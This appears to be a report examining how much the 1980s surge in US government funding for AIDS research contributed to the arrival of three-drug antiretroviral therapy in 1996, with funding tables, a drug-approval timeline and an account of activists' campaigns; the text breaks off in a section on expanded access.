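# The AIDS research funding surge and the arrival of combination antiretroviral therapy

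## HIV, its treatment and the agencies involved

Acquired immunodeficiency syndrome (AIDS) is the late stage of infection with the human immunodeficiency virus (HIV), which slowly destroys the immune system. American doctors reported the first cases in 1981. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, raised its yearly spending on AIDS from about $3 million in 1982 to about $740 million in 1990, while people with the disease and their allies campaigned for more. In 1996 doctors began widely treating patients with three drugs at once, and a usually fatal infection became one that people could live with if they could get the drugs. How much did the increase in funding contribute to the development of this treatment?

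In *Under the Radar*, Tarrés-Freixas, Trinité and colleagues (2025) put the worldwide toll of HIV so far at 91.4 million infections and 44.1 million deaths. At that scale, it matters a great deal whether a treatment arrives a year earlier or later. To judge what the funding could have sped up, we need to know the obstacles to treatment, many of which were biological.

### How the virus works

HIV mainly infects CD4 T cells, the white blood cells that coordinate the immune response. A protein on the virus's surface attaches to the cell's CD4 receptor and then to a second receptor. The membranes of the virus and the cell then fuse, and the core of the virus enters the cell. HIV carries its genes as RNA. Reverse transcriptase, an enzyme the virus brings with it, copies the RNA into DNA, the form in which the cell keeps its own genes. A second viral enzyme, integrase, inserts the copy into the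 cell's chromosomes.

The cell's machinery now reads the viral genes along with its own and produces new viral RNA and long chains of viral protein. These gather under the cell membrane and bud off as new particles, which can't infect anything at first because their proteins are still joined end to end. A third enzyme, protease, cuts the chains into working pieces, and the pieces rearrange into a cone-shaped core around the RNA. The cuts must happen in the right order. Mutations that block a cut or change the order leave misshapen particles that infect poorly, according to Adamson (2012), in *Protease-Mediated Maturation of HIV*.

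In the first weeks the virus multiplies to a typical peak of about 5 million copies per millilitre of blood. The immune response then reduces it to a fairly stable level, typically around 25,000 copies but ranging from a few hundred to a million. Most people notice nothing worse than flu-like symptoms. They then feel well for years, while the virus kills CD4 cells slightly faster than the body replaces them. Tarrés-Freixas and colleagues give 3 to 10 years as the usual time from infection to AIDS without treatment. By then patients have too few CD4 cells to fight off infections that a healthy person would hardly notice, and they die of these infections.

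Some infected cells stop producing virus but keep the viral DNA in their chromosomes. Drugs that stop the virus from copying itself do not act directly on this reservoir of cells, which shrinks so slowly that treatment alone would take more than 60 years to clear it. The combination therapy of 1996 was therefore not a cure, and patients have to stay on treatment for life.

### What the drugs block, and why one was not enough

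Two enzymes matter for the period up to 1996. One of them, reverse transcriptase, copies HIV's RNA into DNA, and drugs called reverse transcriptase inhibitors stop this copying. The first of these drugs, AZT (also called zidovudine), resembles one of the building blocks of DNA, and the enzyme adds it to the growing chain by mistake. *Novel Antiretroviral Therapeutic Strategies for HIV* explains that drugs of this type, called nucleoside analogues, lack the chemical group to which the next block would attach, so the chain ends there. Non-nucleoside inhibitors disable the same enzyme in another way. One of them, nevirapine, reached the US market in June 1996.

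Protease inhibitors act late in the HIV life cycle. Most of them mimic the protein chain as protease is cutting it, but they have a bond the enzyme can't cut, so they block its active site. The infected cell still releases virus particles, but these can't infect other cells. NIH's *The HIV Life Cycle* now lists seven classes of HIV drugs, most of which came after protease inhibitors.

HIV quickly acquires resistance, meaning mutations that let it multiply despite a drug. Its reverse transcriptase makes about 3 errors for every 100,000 letters it copies and doesn't correct them. The genome has about 10,000 letters, so this comes to about one mutation in every three rounds of copying. A person with HIV therefore carries many slightly different viruses. If one of them is resistant to the drug the patient is taking, it keeps multiplying while the others die back, and it soon becomes the most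 common type.

A rough calculation shows why three drugs can succeed where one fails. Suppose that one changed letter makes the virus resistant to drug A, a different one to drug B and a third to drug C. At the error rate above, any given letter changes about once in 33,000 copyings, two given letters change together about once in a billion, and all three about once in 37 trillion. The real odds are more complicated, because viruses can exchange stretches of their genomes and some drugs are harder to resist than others. Resistance to protease inhibitors, as Adamson notes, generally takes two or more mutations. The reasoning still holds, but the protection depends on taking the drugs together. A patient who takes A until it fails, and then B until it fails, allows the virus to develop resistance one step at a time.

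Many patients were treated this way. *Translational HIV-1 research* reports that the standard of care in the Netherlands was a sequence of reverse transcriptase inhibitors, given one at a time, until protease inhibitors arrived. Resistance develops when the virus keeps replicating under inadequate treatment, and *Comparison of the Mechanisms of Drug Resistance* attributes the inadequate treatment of the early years to a shortage of active drugs (today the more usual reason is missed doses). Using AZT more cleverly in 1988 could therefore have had only limited benefit. Doctors needed more drugs, preferably against a second target.

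### Measuring the disease and testing the drugs

Doctors track an HIV infection by measuring the CD4 count and the viral load. The CD4 count is the number of CD4 T cells in a cubic millimetre of blood, and it shows how much of the immune system is left. A count below 200 defines AIDS. In its announcement of the first protease inhibitor, the US Food and Drug Administration gave more than 800 as normal (FDA 1995), though the announcement gives the unit as "milliliter", which must be a mistake. Viral load is the number of copies of HIV RNA in a millilitre of plasma, the liquid part of blood, and it shows how actively the virus is multiplying.

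New drugs go through trials in phases, and *Step 3*, an FDA guide for patients, gives present-day figures for each. Phase 1 involves 20 to 100 people, lasts several months and is used mainly to find a safe dose. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients and lasts up to two years. Phase 3, with 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years, is meant to show whether the drug works. About 70 per cent of drugs pass the first phase, a third pass the second and 25 to 30 per cent pass the third, so only 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter trials pass all three. These are averages over all kinds of medicine, but they help explain why doubling a research budget one year can't double the number of treatments the next.

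A controlled trial randomly assigns patients to the drug or to a comparison, which may be a placebo, an inactive imitation. Without the comparison group, researchers can't distinguish the drug's effects from what would have happened anyway. Geffen and Low (2017), in *When to start antiretroviral treatment?*, report the deaths in the first placebo trial of AZT, which lasted 24 weeks: 1 among 145 patients on the drug and 19 among 137 on placebo. Death and new AIDS-related illnesses are clinical endpoints. A trial that uses clinical endpoints can produce a result within months when patients are dying as fast as they were in that trial, but it may take years when participants are still healthy.

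Instead of waiting for illness or death, a trial can use a surrogate marker, a laboratory measure such as CD4 count or viral load. This saves time but can mislead, since a drug may improve the marker without helping the patient for long. Under accelerated approval, which the FDA introduced in the early 1990s, a company may sell a drug on surrogate evidence while it runs trials that look for clinical benefit. The agency can withdraw the approval if those trials fail. The FDA approved saquinavir, the first protease inhibitor, this way, based on an average gain of 30 to 40 CD4 cells over 16 weeks.

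### Who did what

Each NIH institute has its own field and budget. The National Cancer Institute (NCI) began working on AIDS drugs early. In *The development of antiretroviral therapy and its impact on the HIV-1/AIDS pandemic* (2009), Samuel Broder writes that his NCI group worked on the first ones during a five-year period starting in the mid-1980s. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) became the main NIH funder of AIDS research and paid for the AIDS Clinical Trials Group (ACTG), a network of hospital research centres that tests treatments in patients. According to *The Latest Trends and Evolution of HIV Medication Management*, one of the network's trials, ACTG 019, tested whether AZT helped people who had not yet developed AIDS.

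The FDA decides whether a trial in humans may begin and whether a company may sell the drug afterwards. Drug companies develop the compounds, manufacture them, apply for approval and collect the revenue. The companies were Burroughs Wellcome for AZT, Hoffmann-La Roche for saquinavir, Abbott for ritonavir and Merck for indinavir. A year's supply of AZT cost $10,000 when it came out, according to *Snapshots of an Epidemic*, a chronology by amfAR, a private AIDS research foundation.

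AZT shows how hard it can be to assign credit for a drug. Jerome Horwitz and his colleagues made the compound long before AIDS was known; Martin (2025), in *Pharmacology of Antiviral Drugs*, dates it to 1964 and says it was intended as a cancer drug. Burroughs Wellcome supplied it to NCI under a code name. In June 1985 Broder told an NIH meeting that it worked against the virus in the laboratory. A participant's memoir, *On the Verge of the 3000th Publication*, recalls that the whole audience turned to the company's Dave Barry, who knew what the substance was but declined to tell them.

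Three activist organisations recur in this history. The AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power (ACT UP), which began in New York in 1987, used both street protest and expert argument. In 1988 hundreds of its supporters surrounded the FDA's headquarters to protest against the pace of drug approval. The agency now includes the event in an exhibit on its own history (FDA 2018). Project Inform, in San Francisco, gave patients information about experimental treatments and pressed for access to them. The Treatment Action Group (TAG) broke away from ACT UP in 1992 to focus on how the government planned and ran its research.

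### Timeline

Most of the approval dates below come from the FDA's *HIV/AIDS Historical Time Line 1981-1990* and *HIV/AIDS Historical Time Line 1995-1999*. The years for drugs approved from 1991 to 1994 come from Geffen and Low.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1981 | The US Centers for Disease Control reports the first cases |
| 1983 | Françoise Barré-Sinoussi, Luc Montagnier and their colleagues in Paris isolate the virus; Robert Gallo's group at NCI also isolates it |
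| 1985 | FDA licenses the first antibody test; NCI finds that AZT blocks the virus in the laboratory |
| 19 March 1987 | FDA approves AZT |
| 1988 | ACT UP protests at the FDA; the agency issues rules to speed up drugs for life-threatening diseases |
| 1991–1994 | FDA approves three more nucleoside analogues: didanosine (1991), zalcitabine (1992) and stavudine (1994) |
| 20 November 1995 | FDA approves lamivudine (3TC) for use with AZT |
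| 6 December 1995 | FDA approves saquinavir, 97 days after the application |
| 1 March 1996 | FDA approves ritonavir |
| 13 March 1996 | FDA approves indinavir, 42 days after the application |
| 3 June 1996 | FDA approves a test for viral load |
| 21 June 1996 | FDA approves nevirapine |

### Why the sequence does not settle the cause

The dates in the table can't show on their own how much the treatment depended on public money. Martin, who works in the drug industry, writes of universities, companies, regulators and patient groups that their "collective effort led to rapid advancements". He may well be right, but he doesn't ask what would have happened with less effort, or with the same effort and less public money.

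The epidemic itself drove both research funding and drug development, which makes the effect of the funding hard to isolate. By the end of 1986, the United States had 28,712 reported cases, according to amfAR. An epidemic of that size leads legislators to vote for research, but it also draws scientists to the problem and shows companies a market, and some of those scientists and companies would have come whatever Congress did. The budget also grew most steeply in fiscal years 1986 to 1990, which ran from October 1985 to September 1990. NCI had already found AZT's effect on the virus by the middle of 1985, so the bulk of the surge could not have made the first drug possible.

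Research money brings a treatment forward only if it speeds up the critical path, the sequence of necessary steps that finishes last. Money spent on other steps may still do other good. *Antiretroviral treatment regardless of CD4 count* attributes the change of the mid-1990s to protease inhibitors, evidence that drugs in combination beat single drugs, and the ability to measure viral load. If public money brought the viral load test forward by three years, but company laboratories would have produced the protease inhibitors in 1995 and 1996 regardless, patients would have gained little time. If instead everyone was waiting for one piece of publicly funded work on the structure of protease, a small part of the budget might account for most of the gain.

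A drug trial deals with this kind of problem by having a control group, but nobody can observe the same epidemic in the United States with a flat research budget. The best anyone can do is estimate when the treatment would have arrived without the surge and subtract the date it did arrive. The resulting estimate of the speed-up will always be a judgement. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude that public research contributed nothing because companies put their names on the drugs.

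Anyone who wants to reach a figure has to make several judgements, and the order matters, because each draws on those before it:

1. How much did the government spend on AIDS research, and in which years?
2. How much of the increase did activists cause, and what did they change besides the budget?
3. How well did the research agencies use money that arrived so quickly?
4. Which treatments failed or disappointed before 1996, and why?
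5. Which steps led to protease inhibitors and to three-drug treatment, and who paid for each of them?
6. How much later would the treatment have come without the surge?
7. What did the gain cost, including research on other diseases that the same money could have supported?
8. How far does the answer carry over to proposals for a rapid increase in funding for AI safety, the research that aims to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm?

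## How much was spent on AIDS research, and when

NIH committed about $3.1 billion to AIDS research in fiscal years 1982 through 1991. The fullest account of that money is *The AIDS Research Program of the National Institutes of Health* (1991), a review by the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the US government on health. The review's figures are mostly obligations, meaning sums that NIH committed during a fiscal year, regardless of when laboratories spent them. The 1991 figure is the amount Congress appropriated.

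| Fiscal year | NIH AIDS obligations ($ million) | Growth on previous year | Share of NIH budget | Running total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 3.4 | – | 0.1% | 3.4 |
| 1983 | 21.7 | 546% | 0.5% | 25.0 |
| 1984 | 44.1 | 104% | 1.0% | 69.1 |
| 1985 | 63.7 | 44% | 1.2% | 132.9 |
| 1986 | 134.7 | 111% | 2.5% | 267.5 |
| 1987 | 260.9 | 94% | 4.2% | 528.5 |
| 1988 | 473.3 | 81% | 7.2% | 1,001.7 |
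| 1989 | 602.3 | 27% | 8.4% | 1,604.0 |
| 1990 | 740.5 | 23% | 9.8% | 2,344.5 |
| 1991 | 804.6 | 9% | 9.7% | 3,149.1 |

(The original gives the 1986 share as 2.6 per cent, apparently because of a misprint in the NIH total for that year.)

The epidemic began when inflation was eroding the whole NIH budget, and for the first couple of years the institutes paid for much of their AIDS work by taking funds from other research. Congress first voted extra money in July 1983, which made up about $9 million of the $21.7 million that NIH spent on AIDS that year. Spending began to grow steeply in fiscal year 1986, when Congress started setting aside sums for AIDS in the institutes' regular budgets.

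The percentage increases are a poor guide to when the money arrived. The 546 per cent rise of 1983 added $18 million, while the 81 per cent rise of 1988 added $212 million. The 1988 increase includes $42.7 million that Congress voted for buildings, which NIH expected to commit only in 1989. The Institute of Medicine elsewhere gives the 1988 total without this money, as $430.6 million. On that basis, spending grew by 65 per cent in 1988, and the increases of 1988 and 1989 were almost equal in dollars, at about $170 million and $172 million.

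### Total federal spending and inflation

Total federal spending on AIDS in 1990 was about $3.1 billion, four times the NIH figure, because the government also paid for prevention, medical care and benefits. A table in Steckel's *Federal expenditures for HIV research, education, prevention, medical care, and cash assistance* divides the total into $1,142 million for research, $486 million for prevention and education, $1,187 million for medical care and $249 million for cash assistance.

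The gap between total AIDS spending and research spending widened as more people fell ill. By 1995 the total had reached $6.8 billion, and the research share had fallen from 37 per cent to 23 per cent. Using the total to measure research effort would count hospital bills as research, and the error would grow every year. Steckel's research column is somewhat broader than NIH spending because it includes AIDS research by other agencies.

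Inflation accounts for less of the growth in AIDS research spending in the 1980s than in the years that followed. The usual measure is the biomedical research and development price index, which tracks the cost of doing medical research. According to the Institute of Medicine, the whole NIH budget grew by 112 per cent between 1981 and 1990 but by only 28.8 per cent after adjustment with this index, which implies that the price of research rose by about 65 per cent. Applying the same index to AIDS spending from 1982 to 1990 reduces a 221-fold increase to roughly a 145-fold one, a large correction that still leaves a surge. In 1991, an increase of 8.7 per cent was only 2.7 per cent after inflation.

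### The apparent jump of 1992

The figures for the years after 1991 come from a different source, Johnson (1998), *AIDS Funding for Federal Government Programs*, a Congressional Research Service report. It gives NIH's AIDS funding as $807.5 million in 1991 and $1,047.5 million in 1992. Nearly all of this apparent $240 million increase, which is larger than any in the 1980s, came from a change in which agencies belonged to NIH.

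Until 1992, three research institutes, for mental health, alcoholism and drug abuse, belonged to a separate agency, the Alcohol, Drug Abuse, and Mental Health Administration (ADAMHA). The U.S. Congress broke up the agency in the *ADAMHA Reorganization Act* (1992). The three institutes moved to NIH as research agencies, and the treatment work went to the new Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), according to the National Archives' *Records of the Alcohol, Drug Abuse, and Mental Health Administration*.

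Comparing 1991 with 1992 requires adding the outside agency's funding to NIH's in each year. In 1991 NIH had $807.5 million and ADAMHA had $236.5 million, for a total of $1,044.0 million. In 1992 NIH had $1,047.5 million and SAMHSA had $26.0 million, for a total of $1,073.5 million. The combined total rose by $29.5 million, or 2.8 per cent.

Two other sources support this reading. *AIDS Research at the NIH*, a critique Gonsalves and Harrington wrote for the Treatment Action Group in the month the Act passed (1992), put the 1992 budget at $841.4 million, up 5.2 per cent, using the old boundaries. Subtracting their figure from Johnson's leaves about $206 million for the incoming institutes that year. Steckel's research column covers all agencies, so the move shouldn't affect it. It also rises, by 2.8 per cent, from $1,275 million to $1,311 million. These checks are probably not fully independent,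 since all the numbers must originally come from government budget offices.

The reorganisation took effect on 1 October 1992, the first day of fiscal year 1993, so the three institutes were outside NIH throughout fiscal year 1992. Johnson's figure for 1992 seems to have been restated to include them anyway. His figures rise by 2.3 per cent in 1993, so a reader looking for the effect of the transfer in that year might conclude that it had made no difference.

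The Office of Technology Assessment's *Individual PHS Agencies' and OASH Office of Public Affairs' Anticipated AIDS-Related Grants* lists the mid-1980s projects of two of the three transferred institutes. In fiscal year 1984 the mental health institute supported 14 projects for a total of $1.2 million. Several followed changes in the sexual behaviour of gay men or the psychological effects of being at risk. Others were less closely related to AIDS, including an experiment on about 400 rats that tested how controllable and uncontrollable electric shocks affected their immune systems. The drug abuse institute studied infection among people who injected drugs, and whether drug-taking itself weakened their immunity.

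By 1991 the agency was spending far more, and its mix of research may have changed. Some research of this kind may well have helped to prevent infections. But it is hard to see how it could have sped up the development of a protease inhibitor, so counting it overstates the amount of money that might have brought treatment sooner.

### Two periods of growth, and which came in time

| Fiscal year | NIH AIDS funding, Johnson ($ million) | Growth | All federal HIV research, Steckel ($ million) | Growth |
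|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 807.5 | – | 1,275 | 11.6% |
| 1992 | 1,047.5 | 29.7% (mostly the transfer) | 1,311 | 2.8% |
| 1993 | 1,071.5 | 2.3% | 1,361 | 3.8% |
| 1994 | 1,296.5 | 21.0% | 1,561 | 14.7% |
| 1995 | 1,333.9 | 2.9% | 1,589 | 1.8% |
| 1996 | 1,410.9 | 5.8% | 1,653 | 4.0% |

Excluding the transfer, the budget surged from fiscal year 1986 to 1990 and had one more large increase in fiscal year 1994. In between, growth slowed and the budget probably lost purchasing power. Gonsalves and Harrington report that the directors of the NIH institutes asked for $1,329 million for AIDS in 1993. The President requested $873 million on the old boundaries, an increase of 3.8 per cent, when research inflation was forecast at 5.1 per cent. Gonsalves and Harrington were campaigning for an AIDS budget of $1.6 billion and had reason to stress the decline, but their figures come from NIH and, for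 the 1980s, match the Institute of Medicine's to within half a per cent.

AIDS funding at NIH rose by $225 million in fiscal year 1994, a larger dollar increase than in any year of the surge. To affect the drugs that the FDA approved in December 1995 and March 1996, the money would have had to contribute before the companies applied to sell them. The fiscal year began on 1 October 1993. Counting back from the approval dates, Hoffmann-La Roche must have applied for saquinavir at the end of August 1995, 23 months after the fiscal year began, and Merck for indinavir at the end of January 1996, 28 months after. NIH needed part of that time to award the money, though Congress had ordered it in 1988 to decide AIDS grants within six months instead of the usual nine.

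Projects that began with the 1994 increase had perhaps a year and a half before the companies filed their applications, and a second-phase trial alone can take two years. The protease inhibitors must therefore have existed and been well into development before October 1993, so the increase cannot have led to their discovery. It could have helped with the last trials, with research on how to combine and monitor the drugs, and with treatments that came after 1996.

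The surge, which ran from October 1985 to September 1990, fits better because it came about five to ten years before the approvals, a plausible interval between research and a finished drug. NIH committed $2.2 billion to AIDS over those five years, compared with the $319 million it would have committed had it held spending at its 1985 level of $63.7 million a year. The difference, about $1.9 billion, is the best simple measure of the surge, although it ignores inflation and assumes that spending would otherwise have stayed flat, which seems unlikely in a growing epidemic.

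Most of the surge came late in those five years. NIH committed $396 million in the first two and $1.8 billion in the last three. Judging how much of the surge could have contributed to a result therefore requires dating the work that led to it. If a discovery essential to protease inhibitors was made in September 1987, NIH had by then committed only $528 million to AIDS since the epidemic began, much of it for other purposes. If the discovery was made in 1990, NIH had already committed more than $2 billion.

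### What the money was for

NIH sorted its AIDS spending by purpose from 1984, and the Institute of Medicine reproduces the breakdown. The 1990 figures are estimates and add up to slightly more than NIH's final total for that year. Pathogenesis, in the second line, means how the virus causes disease.

| Purpose ($ million) | 1985 | 1987 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapies | 10.8 (17%) | 122.1 (47%) | 305.8 (41%) |
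| Epidemiology and pathogenesis | 45.0 (71%) | 99.7 (38%) | 254.0 (34%) |
| Vaccines | 4.8 (8%) | 26.2 (10%) | 83.9 (11%) |
| Public education, blood safety and tests | 3.1 (5%) | 12.8 (5%) | 21.1 (3%) |
| Research across several fields | – | – | 87.5 (12%) |
| Total | 63.7 | 260.9 | 752.7 |

In 1985 most of the money went on finding out what AIDS was and how it spread. Within two years the therapies budget had grown elevenfold and become the largest item. From 1988 the proportions hardly changed: about 40 per cent for therapies, a third for epidemiology and pathogenesis, and a tenth for vaccines. Therapies received a total of about $940 million from 1984 to 1990.

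The accounts don't show exactly how much of this went towards new drugs against HIV. In 1990, $27.5 million of the therapies money paid for buying and distributing drugs. A second classification, which government health agencies also used, divides that year's therapies budget into $163.7 million for development and $140.0 million for clinical trials. But the Institute of Medicine could not separate drugs that act on HIV from drugs that kept AIDS patients alive by treating their other infections and cancers.

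The therapies line also leaves out work that might have mattered a great deal to drug designers. The second classification has a basic research category for HIV and its genome, which received $66.3 million in 1990, and a laboratory studying the structure of a viral enzyme could easily have been counted there. Although the therapies budget is too broad in one respect and too narrow in another, it does show that only part of the $740 million went to the search for a treatment.

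NIAID, the institute behind the trials network, received 53 per cent of the 1990 money, and NCI received 20 per cent.

### The total to 1995

NIH had committed $7.9 billion to AIDS research by the end of September 1995, about two months before the FDA approved saquinavir. This total combines the Institute of Medicine's figures for 1982 to 1991 with Johnson's for 1992 to 1995. It is not adjusted for inflation, and a dollar bought considerably more research in 1983 than in 1995.

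The combined figures also span the 1992 transfer of three institutes to NIH. If the three institutes continued to spend about $206 million a year on AIDS, they account for roughly $800 million of the total, and the rest of NIH spent about $7.1 billion. Steckel's figures, which cover HIV research by all federal agencies, add up to $10.5 billion over the same years. Which total to use depends on the question, but comparing the narrow one for an early year with the wide one for a later year would overstate the growth in spending.

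The smaller disagreements between sources don't matter. For 1991, for example, they give $799.8 million, $804.6 million and $807.5 million, a spread of about 1 per cent. A bigger problem is that the definition of AIDS research changed. NIH at first defined it narrowly, to encourage established scientists to change fields. In 1990 it began to include closely related work in immunology and microbiology, so some of the later growth may be research that NIH was already funding under another name. The count also starts in 1982, so it omits the research that the government supported in the 1970s, as part of its campaign against cancer, on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. The Institute of Medicine judged that the early progress on AIDS would have been impossible without that work.

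NIH had committed 30 per cent of the $7.9 billion, or $2.3 billion, by September 1990, and it committed a third of the total in fiscal years 1994 and 1995. The amount relevant to discovering the drugs used in the 1996 treatment, as opposed to testing them, is therefore probably closer to $2.3 billion than to the full total.

These figures cover only US government money. They exclude what other governments and charities paid for, including the French research that first isolated the virus, and what drug companies spent on their own chemists, factories and trials. The $7.9 billion is what NIH spent on AIDS research of every kind. The treatment of 1996 depended on only part of that spending, together with private and foreign money.

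## How much of the increase activists caused, and what else they changed

NIH's AIDS spending more than doubled in fiscal year 1986 and nearly doubled again in fiscal year 1987. ACT UP, the protest group that became famous for demanding AIDS research, began in March 1987, about five months into the second of those years. The group therefore can't have started the surge, but it may have helped to keep it going.

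A protest can normally affect only the budget for a fiscal year that hasn't begun. The table matches each main campaign with the first budget it could have changed.

| Event | Date | First budget it could have changed | Growth in NIH AIDS funding that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT UP begins | March 1987 | 1988 | 81% (65% without money for buildings) |
| Protest at the FDA | October 1988 | 1990 | 23% |
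| Protest at NIH | May 1990 | 1991 | 9% |
| TAG publishes its critique of NIH | 1992 | 1993 | 2% |
| Congress strengthens the Office of AIDS Research | 1993 | 1994 | 21% |

The surge's largest increase in dollars came in the 1988 budget, the first that ACT UP could have changed. If ACT UP caused all the spending above the 1987 level in the following three years, it would account for about $1.0 billion of the $1.9 billion that the surge added above the 1985 rate of spending. If its influence began with the 1989 budget, it could have caused at most about $400 million.

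Both figures are upper limits, and activists' contribution was probably well below them. The President had sent Congress his 1988 budget before ACT UP existed. ACT UP did want the government to pay for more research, but its main target in 1987 and 1988 was the FDA, according to *Impure Science* (Epstein, 1996), a sociologist's history of the conflicts over AIDS research.

### Who asked for the money first

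In late 1986 a joint committee of the National Academy of Sciences and the Institute of Medicine called on the government to quadruple its spending on AIDS research to $1 billion a year. Mcdonald reported at the time, in *AIDS Funding Outlook Hazy*, that the proposal's future was uncertain in both Congress and the Reagan administration. Senator Lowell Weicker, a Connecticut Republican who chaired the subcommittee that handled most AIDS funding, supported it, but his spokesman couldn't say whether $1 billion was realistic for 1990. Federal agencies spent $1,142 million on AIDS research that year, by Steckel's count.

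Individual scientists were asking for money too. According to Pendlebury's *AIDS In The USA*, Paul Naylor, an AIDS researcher at George Washington University, called in the spring of 1987 for the government to triple its AIDS budget of nearly half a billion dollars (which must have included more than research, since NIH had $261 million). About a year later, when the President was requesting $2.2 billion for 1989, Naylor thought spending was near the most that the available researchers could use effectively.

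The epidemic itself put pressure on Congress. The United States had about 9,000 reported cases when the first international AIDS conference met in 1985 and more than 28,000 by the end of 1986. Infections from donated blood had shown that the disease could reach people outside the groups first affected, and fear of wider spread probably made members more willing to vote for research money.

Gay organisations were active well before ACT UP, and they had potential allies such as Henry Waxman, who chaired the House health subcommittee and represented West Hollywood. But the organisations concentrated on prevention, antibody testing, discrimination and care. In May 1986 John James, a former computer programmer who had just started the newsletter *AIDS Treatment News*, complained that community groups had stayed out of treatment issues altogether. Lobbying by gay organisations may well have helped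 with the early budgets, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the rising number of cases.

### Evidence from other diseases

In *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding* (2012), the sociologist Rachel Kahn Best tested whether advocacy brings in research money by comparing 53 diseases from 1989 to 2007. For each year she recorded a disease's federal research funding, the amount of advocacy for it, and the number and characteristics of the people it affected. Diseases with strong advocacy organisations received millions of dollars more, according to the University of Michigan's *Disease advocacy has changed how medical research is funded*. AIDS and breast cancer were among the diseases that gained, and the Los Angeles Times (2012) noted that some of the gains came at the expense of diseases with weaker lobbies.

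This makes it more plausible that AIDS activists influenced funding, but it doesn't show how much they did so in the 1980s, because the data begin in 1989, after the fastest growth. A worsening disease also attracts both advocates and funding, so some of the association may not be an effect of advocacy, even after accounting for the number of patients. Best also pointed out, in remarks quoted by Healio (2012), that the NIH budget was expanding rapidly in the years she studied.

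A second study, Hegde and Sampat's *Can Private Money Buy Public Science?*, found that lobbying for research on rare diseases was associated with more political support for those diseases. Political support does not guarantee a grant, however, and by 1988 AIDS was not a rare disease with a little-known lobby.

Best also observed that lung cancer and liver disease lose out on funding because of stigma, and pancreatic cancer because patients often die before they can tell their stories. AIDS was both stigmatised and deadly, but it did well partly because people with HIV usually felt healthy for years and many of their allies weren't infected. Epstein cites a survey of 413 members of ACT UP in New York, in which most did not have the virus and more than half had taken part in demonstrations before they joined. Gay men also already had organisations and newspapers that helped them find one another,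 unlike heart patients, for example.

### The increase of 1994 and the Office of AIDS Research

The best evidence that activists influenced the budget comes from after the surge. In 1992 TAG published a critique of NIH's AIDS programme and campaigned for a larger, better-planned one. The following year Congress passed the NIH Revitalization Act, which gave the Office of AIDS Research authority to plan and evaluate the research, set priorities and determine each institute's AIDS budget. The office had existed since 1988 but had lacked the power to direct the many institutes that worked on AIDS. Others also sought reform, and the NIH Office of AIDS Research's *OAR History* attributes the push to "concerned scientists, legislators, and community representatives".

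NIH's AIDS funding then rose by $225 million in fiscal year 1994. TAG's campaign may have contributed, but so may the change of President in January 1993. Either way, the money came too late to fund the discovery of the protease inhibitors that the FDA approved two years later.

The office soon lost some of its new power over money. Congress gave it the AIDS research budget for 1995 but gave the 1996 money directly to the institutes. Johnson reports that the House of Representatives wanted NIH to be free to follow scientific opportunity. Under a compromise for 1997, the directors of NIH and of the office would agree on a total, which the office would then distribute.

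### What the protesters wanted from the FDA

On 11 October 1988 more than a thousand demonstrators converged on the FDA's headquarters in Rockville, Maryland, and police arrested about 200. ACT UP had prepared a 35-page handbook on drug regulation for its members and reduced it to a few demands for the press:

- Patients should have access to a drug once early trials had shown that it was safe and might work.
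- Researchers should replace placebo-controlled trials with other designs.
- Participants in trials should be free to take drugs that prevent the infections that kill people with AIDS.
- Trials should admit people from all affected groups, including women, people of colour and people who inject drugs.
- Insurers should pay for experimental treatment.

None of these was a demand for a larger research budget. Two weeks later activists met FDA officials with a short list of priorities, and combining street protest with detailed negotiation became their usual method.

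The activists had to learn the science first. Mark Harrington, who had studied German critical theory and was writing film scripts when he joined ACT UP, stayed up one night listing the words he didn't understand. The list grew into a 50-page glossary for members. Iris Long, who had been a pharmaceutical chemist for 20 years, also helped them. Epstein found that once activists could discuss trials in technical language, many researchers felt obliged to answer their arguments.

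In one of those arguments, over access, Ellen Cooper, who headed the FDA's division for antiviral drugs, warned that if patients could easily get unproven drugs, few would enter the controlled trials that show which drugs work. Martin Delaney of Project Inform replied that the restrictions were already ruining the trials. Patients who joined only to get a drug would mix and share their pills to reduce the risk of getting only placebo, secretly take other treatments, or drop out. This makes the drug and placebo groups more alike and can hide a real benefit. One man in a large AZT trial discovered that he was on placebo and began taking an unapproved drug from the underground market. Both dangers were real, and how much each mattered depended on the trial.

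### Trials that activists ran or reshaped

The clearest benefit from activism before 1996 came from a trial of pentamidine, a drug that patients inhaled to prevent deadly *Pneumocystis* pneumonia. Researchers in NIAID's trials programme rated it a high priority in February 1987 but didn't begin recruiting patients until June 1988. In May 1987, activists asked NIAID's director, Anthony Fauci, to recommend the drug, but he refused because there were no data on whether it worked. Two community groups then tested it themselves: the Community Research Initiative in New York, which people with AIDS helped to run, and a consortium of doctors in San Francisco.

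NIAID turned down the San Francisco group's request for funding, so the manufacturer and the University of California paid instead. In 1989 the FDA approved inhaled pentamidine for prevention based on these two groups' evidence, the first time it had approved a drug on community research alone. Activists and their doctors achieved this while NIH's much larger programme was still getting organised, and the growth in NIH's budget had little to do with it.

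Activists later gained seats inside that programme. Harrington credits ACT UP's "Storm the NIH" protest with opening all the research committees of the AIDS Clinical Trials Group to activists and people with HIV. In *The discovery of HAART and the push for evidence-based HIV treatment*, he adds that the protest led to much more research on the infections and cancers that killed most patients. He took part in these events, and some activists had begun attending the group's meetings in 1989, so the protest probably sped up a change already under way. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) records that activists were full voting members by 1995.

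Activists who sat on research committees did not always have influence. In 1992 Harrington was on the committee planning a trial of saquinavir, and he questioned the dose because Roche had not established the highest dose patients could tolerate. According to *Ten Texts on Saquinavir* (Harrington, 2001), a collection of TAG documents with his commentary, the committee's chair and the lead investigator went into the hallway with the company's representative, looked over some figures, and came back to say that the dose was fine. Roche admitted in 1997 that the dose was too low.

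### Expanded access, or the parallel track

Before these reforms, a patient outside a trial had few legal ways to get an unapproved drug. In March 1987 the FDA announced a formal category that let doctors apply to give such drugs to terminally ill patients, but activists thought this merely put the existing case-by-case practice in writing. In July 1988 the agency allowed people to import small quantities of unapproved AIDS drugs for their own use.

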